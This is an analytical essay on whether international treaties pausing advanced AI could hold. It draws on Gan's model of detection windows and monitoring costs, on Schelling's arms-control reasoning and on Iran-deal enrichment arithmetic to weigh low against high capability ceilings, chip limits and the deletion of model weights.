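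Who holds the model therefore matters a great deal. If its weights, the numbers that training produces, stay in a few audited data centres, a cheater has to steal them or take over one of the data centres. Once the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough chips can try to break out.

Easy conversion also limits what a cheater gains. If both sides' permitted models are about equally good, a rival can convert its own too, so the cheater's lead lasts only as long as the rival takes to notice the breach and decide to respond. The cheater is then almost certain to finish the conversion but may gain little from it. The danger is greatest when a lead of a few weeks is enough to do lasting harm, as it might be in hacking, or when only one side has a model worth converting.

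### Gan's shrinking window

Gan models one of these causes, the growth of compute, in an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to get from the Automated Coder, which can do the engineering work of machine learning, to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, but four times as much compute only doubles the pace of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year.

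The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader:

monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × (leader's level − follower's level)

The last term is diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader to the follower. It accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start but fades as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. So if the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

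Suppose both countries pause, and the follower later starts again in secret. The gap between them has not changed, but the follower has more chips than when the pause began, so it catches up sooner. Gan treats this catch-up period, counted from the start of the breach, as the time the leader has to detect the breach and respond. It falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later.

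He then asks whether each country would keep the agreement. In his example, the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country. A secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time is worth 3.2, a race is worth 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. If the leader finds the breach in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only the value of a race. Cheating is therefore worth no more than 2.5 if monitoring has at least a 32% chance of detecting it within the window, which takes 0.032 findings a month at the start.

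If the countries left monitoring at that level, cheating would become more attractive as the pause went on, although the prize stayed at 3.2:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Chance that a secret advance succeeds | Average value of cheating (keeping the agreement = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 68% | 2.50 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 72% | 2.59 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 76% | 2.67 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 80% | 2.75 |
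| 24 | 5.74 | 83% | 2.83 |

The countries could pay for more monitoring, but the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Monitoring costs 27 for each finding per month, so neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month. At that level, deterring a breach requires a window of at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth.

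Changing one assumption at a time moves that date a long way:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
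| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control after a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

Matched safety research makes the agreement worth more, though it doesn't slow the follower down. While both countries comply, it cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 6.8%. Each country then has less reason to cheat and will pay for more monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is long enough. The example stops applying at month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, because from then on the scheduled restart would come before a secret advance could succeed.

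If the follower has as many chips as the leader but still lags by six months, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up when it cheats from the first day. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which costs more than either country would pay. Halving the price of monitoring would make an agreement possible even in this case, so whether close rivals can reach one may depend on the cost of monitoring.

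### How much to trust the dates

The shrinking window follows from the structure of the model, but the dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. He writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control in his game. The starting lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and he calculated the speed of diffusion from them rather than measuring it. In a simpler version of his model, raising the starting lag from six months to eight, with the same catch-up time, lowers diffusion's share of the follower's progress from 80% to 58%.

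Even with the most monitoring the countries in the model will pay for, a secret advance at the start of the pause succeeds about half the time. The follower complies because failure would leave it much worse off. Keeping the chance of success below 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would buy.

Gan also assumes that passing the leader's frozen position is decisive. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts after three years and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The follower therefore gains nothing by cheating if what matters is reaching the top first.

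Whether the agreement can hold also depends on the risk of catastrophe. Gan's game assumes a 40% chance that a full race ends in catastrophe, but the scenario he draws on puts it at 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart and join the race, so its threat to do so isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Six months of safety research make a race survivable enough for the threat to work, so the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A breach found before that period might go unanswered.

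### Five years, or no new chips

Plan A's pause would last five years. Extending the same equations over that period gives the follower a catch-up time of about 3.5 months after three years, 2 months after four and 1.1 months after five. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the agreement would fail more than three years before the planned restart. For the agreement to last nearly to the end, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth as much.

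Rodriguez and Cox estimate that verification would cost single-digit billions of dollars for the first hardware and perhaps add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, which seems small beside the stakes. Gan's follower cheats with its whole research programme, which audited data centres should prevent. If inspectors could hold it to 1% of its chips, its research capacity would be a tenth as large. Since capacity doubles every year, this would set the follower back by about 40 months, and the agreement could hold until about month 59. This calculation favours the cheater because it assumes that a tiny project learns from the leader as fast as a large one, when copying also takes chips. Inspections may be more valuable for limiting a cheater's chips than for catching it.

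Still, every extra year helps a hidden project. Plan A's supporters use this argument against a permanent pause. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they say that the longer a pause lasts, the greater the risk that somebody secretly builds superintelligence. Gan's example also freezes AI at the Automated Coder, while Plan A would freeze it at the level of top human experts, so a cheater under Plan A would have much less progress left to make.

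A treaty could also stop the growth of compute. If the follower's research capacity never grows and Gan's other starting values stay the same, its catch-up time remains about 15 months throughout the pause. This is longer than the baseline's 12 months because the baseline follower also gains chips during the breach. It is more than twice the 6.89 months the agreement needs, and because it does not shrink, a five-year pause is no harder to sustain than a one-year pause.

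But a freeze on chips would not stop methods from improving. Gan's model has no term for legal progress in methods during the pause, and a threefold improvement each year would help a cheater nearly as much as the fourfold growth in compute that he assumes. With chips frozen but research allowed, the agreement would last roughly two years instead of nineteen months. If both continued, together they would amount to twelvefold growth a year, and the agreement would last close to the 10.9 months that Gan finds for sixteenfold growth. Limits on chips therefore cannot replace the MIRI draft's ban on research.

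A freeze would also hold back the legal economy, since every customer of a permitted tool uses chips. Fewer people would benefit from the tools, so a general agent would add more by comparison. The freeze could therefore lengthen the breakout time but also increase the value gap.

Even if a ban froze both chips and methods, it would still leave a capable general model that needs little more than permission to act. Its owner would have no catching up to do and might need only weeks to break out. Inspectors could lengthen that time only by keeping the model weaker from the start. *AI breakout time*, a proposal on LessWrong, would set a ban's limit by how long a skilled team would need to get past it.

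## Where to set the limit: a low ceiling or a high one

A high ceiling permits strong AI tools, so a general agent may add little to them, but a cheater needs little further work to build one. A low ceiling leaves a cheater with more work to do but also more to gain. Governments faced both problems when they tried to limit nuclear weapons. Limits on missiles show how the gain from cheating changes with the ceiling, and limits on uranium enrichment show how the remaining work changes.

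### What a few hidden missiles are worth

The American economist Thomas Schelling worked on the first half during the Cold War. In *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, a chapter of a 1960 book, Schelling (1980) imagines two countries that agree to limit their missiles. Each needs 100 of its missiles to survive a surprise attack, so that it can hit back hard enough to deter one. Each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, so every full round of attack halves the number of targets left. The last column shows how many more missiles an attacker needs than it may legally own.

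| Missiles permitted to each side | Missiles an attacker needs | Ratio | Missiles it would have to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 | 1 to 1 | a handful |
| 400 | just over 800 | 2 to 1 | just over 400 |
| 800 | just over 2,400 | 3 to 1 | just over 1,600 |

Schelling concludes that a limit on missiles looks more stable the more missiles it permits. He says an advantage of 2 or 3 to 1 might be enough when both sides have few missiles, but it might take 10 to 1 when they have many. The 10 to 1 figure is loose, since in his own example it would apply only once each side had about 100,000 missiles. He also calls the model greatly simplified and too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races over disarmament.

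*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of Schelling's 1960 essay, extends the point to disarmament in general. If cheating matters more in a world with few arms, an arms race that restarts from a low level may be more violent. Schelling thought Americans stayed calm about Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, because they had so many weapons that no single achievement could upset the balance. He and Morton Halperin published a book on arms control in 1961, from which Gan takes the idea that arms control is cooperation between potential enemies.

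The same reasoning favors a high ceiling for AI. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could do about 10^25 FLOP of training in four months, ten times the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. If the limit were 10^27, the same run would reach only 1% of it, and the cheater would probably get a worse model than the ones its rivals used every day. The MIRI draft reduces the temptation to cheat under its lower limit by keeping existing AI in use, so a hidden model would also have to beat the best ones from before the treaty.

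But missiles deter an attack if they would survive it, while good AI tools protect a country only if people have used them to repair its software and improve its defences. A legal AI model can also do a lot of the work of building its successor. In that respect it is more like enriched uranium than a missile, since a legal missile doesn't help a country build an illegal one.

### How much of the work is already done

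Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Many power stations use fuel with 3% to 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by removing other uranium atoms. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If the centrifuges lose none of those 7, they must remove about 800 of the other 993 to reach 3.67%.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. They first give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its share of uranium-235:

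V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is then the total value of the product and the waste, minus the total value of the uranium that went in. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, making one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of work. Starting from 3.67% uranium takes only 52 units, and starting from 20% takes fewer than 16. So 73% of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 3.67%, and 92% by the time it reaches 20%.

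In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its enrichment for a number of years. The deal aimed to keep Iran at least one year away from having enough material for a bomb. It capped purity at 3.67%, the stock at 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, and the number of working centrifuges at its main plant at about 5,000. The centrifuges were an old model that does roughly 0.9 units of work a year each. Inspectors count about 28 kg of 90% uranium as enough for one bomb, which gives these times:

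| What Iran starts with | Share of the work already done | Time left with the permitted centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 0% | 14 months |
| The permitted 300 kg at 3.67%, then natural uranium | 18% | 12 months |
| As much 3.67% uranium as it needs | 73% | 4 months |
| As much 20% uranium as it needs | 92% | 5 weeks |

These times are rough, because real plants waste some effort and Iran might have reinstalled machines from storage. But the second row comes out at almost exactly the year that the negotiators wanted. If they had capped only the purity, Iran could have built up a large legal stock and been four months from a bomb. The deal worked on paper because it limited the material, the amount of it and the machines together. (The United States left the deal in 2018.)

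### A ceiling measured in years

A proposal that its author rushed out in September 2026, before the summit between Trump and Xi, would use the same method for AI. It would set the limit at the strongest AI from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need years to reach something gravely dangerous, whereas most plans for a pause would set it at the strongest AI that is still safe. By "gravely dangerous" the author means AI that improves itself without human help or could help someone carry out a biological weapons attack.

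The target is a breakout time of at least two to three years, chosen partly because nobody can predict AI progress precisely. A limit that negotiators believe gives them three years might give them only one, which is still enough for slow institutions to react. If negotiators aimed for one year and were off by the same factor, they would have four months.

The author thinks that, at the current pace, AI is only one to two years from improving itself without help. A freeze at today's best models would therefore probably miss the target of a two-year breakout time, so the author would delete the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deletion can set developers back only to the best model with public weights, which the author estimates is six to eight months behind. That would make the breakout time 18 to 32 months, so deletion alone might not reach two years.

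Governments could lengthen the breakout time by limiting chips. In the author's example, a ban that permits GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that permits the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. New chips may be easier to control than centrifuges were, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It makes about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. Suppliers in the West, China and Russia can all make most of the parts for a centrifuge. But Iran had no bombs when it signed its nuclear deal, whereas a huge stock of AI chips already exists.

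### Is enrichment really simpler than AI?

The author argues that AI needs a bigger safety margin than uranium because each better AI model speeds up the development of the next, while each pound of enriched uranium takes as much work as the last.

The work of enriching uranium grows in proportion to the quantity produced, so the material for a second bomb takes as much work as the material for the first. The work does not grow in proportion to purity. Going from 0.7% to 3.67% covers only 3 of the 89 percentage points between natural and weapons-grade uranium, yet it takes 73% of the work. In both uranium enrichment and AI, a developer at a permitted level that looks far from the forbidden one may already have done most of the work needed to reach the forbidden level.

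The real difference from uranium enrichment is that better AI speeds up a laboratory's research, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. Gan's model includes this effect on a scale from 0, the Automated Coder, to 1, the AI that surpasses human scientists. With the same chips, research is ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. At full speed, the leading country needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and 3 months to cover the second.

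The next table uses Gan's equations to show how long a country would need to get from different ceilings to the top of the scale if its stock of chips stopped growing. As before, 1% of the chips gives a tenth of the speed.

| Ceiling on Gan's scale | Time to the top with all its chips | Time with 1% of its chips | Share of its chips that would keep the time at 32 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 months | 26 years | 100% |
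| 0.25 | 16 months | 14 years | 26% |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 6 years | 6% |
| 0.75 | 3 months | 2 years | under 1% |

A ceiling at the bottom of the scale would meet the two-year target even if the country left the ban openly and used everything it had. A ceiling halfway up would meet it only if inspectors could confine the country to a small part of its chips. In this model, halving the chips lengthens the breakout time by about 41%, as much as lowering the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.39 does. The author's exchange of chips for model strength therefore seems plausible for small steps. It is much harder for a large step, since keeping a breakout time of 32 months with the ceiling at 0.5 would mean giving up 94% of the chips.

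Engineers can calculate the remaining work quite accurately for uranium, but nobody can do that for AI, and Gan's figures are only illustrative. This uncertainty is a better argument for a wide margin than the claim about linearity.

### Trading value against time

The net-gain formula shows how a longer distance and a smaller prize can replace each other. Take the actor from the earlier example after safety research has cut its risk of losing control to 10%. With the loss still at 200 and the value gap at 100, finishing is worth 70 to it, and being stopped costs it 40. If its chance of finishing is 30%, the net gain from breaking out is 0.3 × 70 − 0.7 × 40 = −7, and the actor stays in the ban. Better tools can change this in two ways:

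| Permitted tools | Value gap (G) | Chance of finishing (q) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tools under a low ceiling | 100 | 30% | −7 |
| Better tools that only shorten the crossing | 100 | 50% | +15 |
| Better tools that also do much of an agent's work | 60 | 50% | −3 |

The same improvement in AI can break a ban or leave it about as safe as before, depending on whether the permitted tools capture the value that an agent would bring. How much of that value they capture varies a lot between jobs.

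The chance of finishing depends on time. If inspectors again have a 5% chance of finding a secret project each month, it has a 30% chance of staying hidden if it takes about 23 months and a 50% chance if it takes about 14. If discovery is the only thing that can stop the project, each value gap has a shortest breakout time that still deters this actor:

| Value gap (G) | Breaking out pays if the chance of finishing is above | Shortest breakout time that deters |
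|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 20 months |
| 80 | 43% | 16 months |
| 60 | 54% | 12 months |
| 40 | 71% | 7 months |
| 30 | 85% | 3 months |
| 22 | never pays | none |

A ban can work at either end of this table. With a low ceiling, an agent is very valuable, but building one takes so long that somebody would probably find the project. With a very high ceiling, a cheater could finish in weeks but would gain too little to justify the risk of losing control.

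The trouble lies with ceilings in the middle of Gan's scale. Suppose a ceiling at the bottom leaves a value gap of 100 and a breakout time of 20 months. Raising it to the middle cuts the breakout time by about three quarters, to 5 months. To offset this, the value gap would have to fall to about 35, which means the permitted tools would have to provide nearly two thirds of the value an agent used to add.

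Permitted AI tools might eventually replace what a cheater wants from general AI, but probably not at first. AI has become good at writing code sooner than at most other work, and building an agent takes a lot of code. If the ceiling starts low and rises, the tools are therefore likely to help someone build a banned agent before they can replace it. The temptation to cheat would grow for a while before it shrank, and no one knows how long that would last.

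A higher ceiling also gives the members of the ban more to withhold from a country that breaks it. In the second row of the first table, raising the penalty from 40 to 70 would reduce the net gain from +15 to zero. Losing access to excellent medical, scientific and business AI could plausibly add that much for a country whose economy depended on it, whereas a country that has only the AI of 2025 has less to lose. But this works only if other members can cut the country off. A state that runs copies of the permitted models on its own chips would keep using them.

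### A limit that stays put, and one that moves

A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models as training methods improve. If methods improved threefold a year, governments would have to lower the 10^24 limit to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to hold capability steady. A single H100 could do that much training in about seven weeks, so inspectors would have to watch individual machines, many of them in universities and small companies.

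Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds later. They prefer to start low because nobody knows how much compute makes a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high is a far worse mistake than setting it too low. Schelling's missile example is a reason to doubt that a low limit is always the cautious choice, since a low limit also makes a hidden project more valuable. But a limit that turns out to be too low is easier to correct than one that is too high, because governments can raise it whenever they like and nobody has to give anything back.

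The September proposal would also let the ceiling fall. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority running the pause might order the deletion of the strongest permitted model and go back to its predecessor, which was 20% weaker. If someone published a model above the ceiling, the authority would cut the number of chips anyone may hold. This plan depends on the research ban mostly working. If methods kept improving threefold a year, they would gain 20% every two months, and the authority would be deleting models six times a year.

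Schelling had reasons to distrust limits that need so much adjustment. He noticed that the limits enemies keep are simple and often all-or-nothing. A rule against any use of nuclear weapons is much easier to keep than a rule about which sizes or targets are acceptable, and a halt to all weapons tests is less likely to erode than a halt to some. Detailed prohibitions also go out of date quickly. By the time negotiators agree on what to permit, he wrote, new evidence may have shown that their reasons were wrong.

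The second observation also counts against a fixed ceiling, which cannot respond to new evidence. The first mostly concerns unwritten understandings, where each side has to guess the other's rule from its behaviour. A treaty with inspectors and a published number doesn't have that problem. Still, every change to the number would reopen the negotiation, and a country that was losing from it could stall. The parties would do better to agree in advance on a formula for moving the ceiling, though they would still have to agree on the measurements that go into it.

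If the ceiling rises on a schedule, everyone will eventually have the forbidden AI, so a cheater can gain only a head start. Plan A would pause for 60 months. A secret project that needs 24 months would finish 36 months before the restart if it began on the first day, and would gain nothing if it began in month 36. If the ceiling rose in small steps, and each step came sooner than a hidden project could reach it, secret work on the next step would never be worthwhile. A cheater would have to aim several steps ahead, which would take longer and give inspectors more time to find the project.

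The drawback of a rising ceiling is that it moves everyone closer to a general agent. Gan finds that a slowdown lets a follower catch up faster later, even if it preserves the leader's lead. A schedule also raises the ceiling whether or not safety research has kept pace. If governments tie each rise to safety results, as Fudenberg and Koh's model would suggest, staying in the ban becomes more valuable, but nobody knows when the next rise will come, and an impatient state could decide that it never will. The limits in the Iran nuclear deal followed a calendar, and critics objected that Iran's breakout time would shrink as the limits expired.

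### Who pays when the ceiling comes down

Lowering a ceiling takes away something that people already use. If governments deleted the models that the September proposal names, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose what they had spent on them, and their customers would have to rebuild whatever relied on those models. The proposal includes no compensation, and the models it names are all American. Chinese companies that train their own models on the answers of stronger ones would lose a source of progress, but nobody could recall the weights they had already published. Scher and colleagues accept that their own agreement would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

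Schelling suggested that the more measures negotiators put into one package, the more the advantages to each side cancel out. For instance, governments could pair the deletions with a ban on publishing the weights of strong models, which would probably hurt Chinese developers more.

Even a fair package would affect the two countries' security differently. Deletion lengthens the time everyone needs to reach dangerous AI, but it also moves the leader back towards the follower, so the follower needs less time to pass it. In Gan's model, an agreement between countries with equal AI holds only if a cheater's lead would have to reach about seven months before it became decisive. Deletion would help a government that mainly fears losing control of AI, but it could leave a leading government worse off if that government mainly fears domination by its rival.

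Deletion is also hard to check. When Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, inspectors could weigh it. AI companies do not publish the sizes of their best models, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A secret copy poses the same problem as Schelling's hidden missile, but takes almost no effort to hide. It gives its owner no advantage while the model is legal, but once everyone else has deleted theirs, it may be the strongest AI in the world, and its owner did not have to train it.

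A copy still needs chips to run. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave uninspected have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, just enough for one copy of such a model. One copy would be useful to a small research team, but not to an army or a large company. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, so cutting chips is easier to verify than deleting models. But cutting chips would also burden every user of AI, including hospitals and small firms that never had access to the models that caused the concern.
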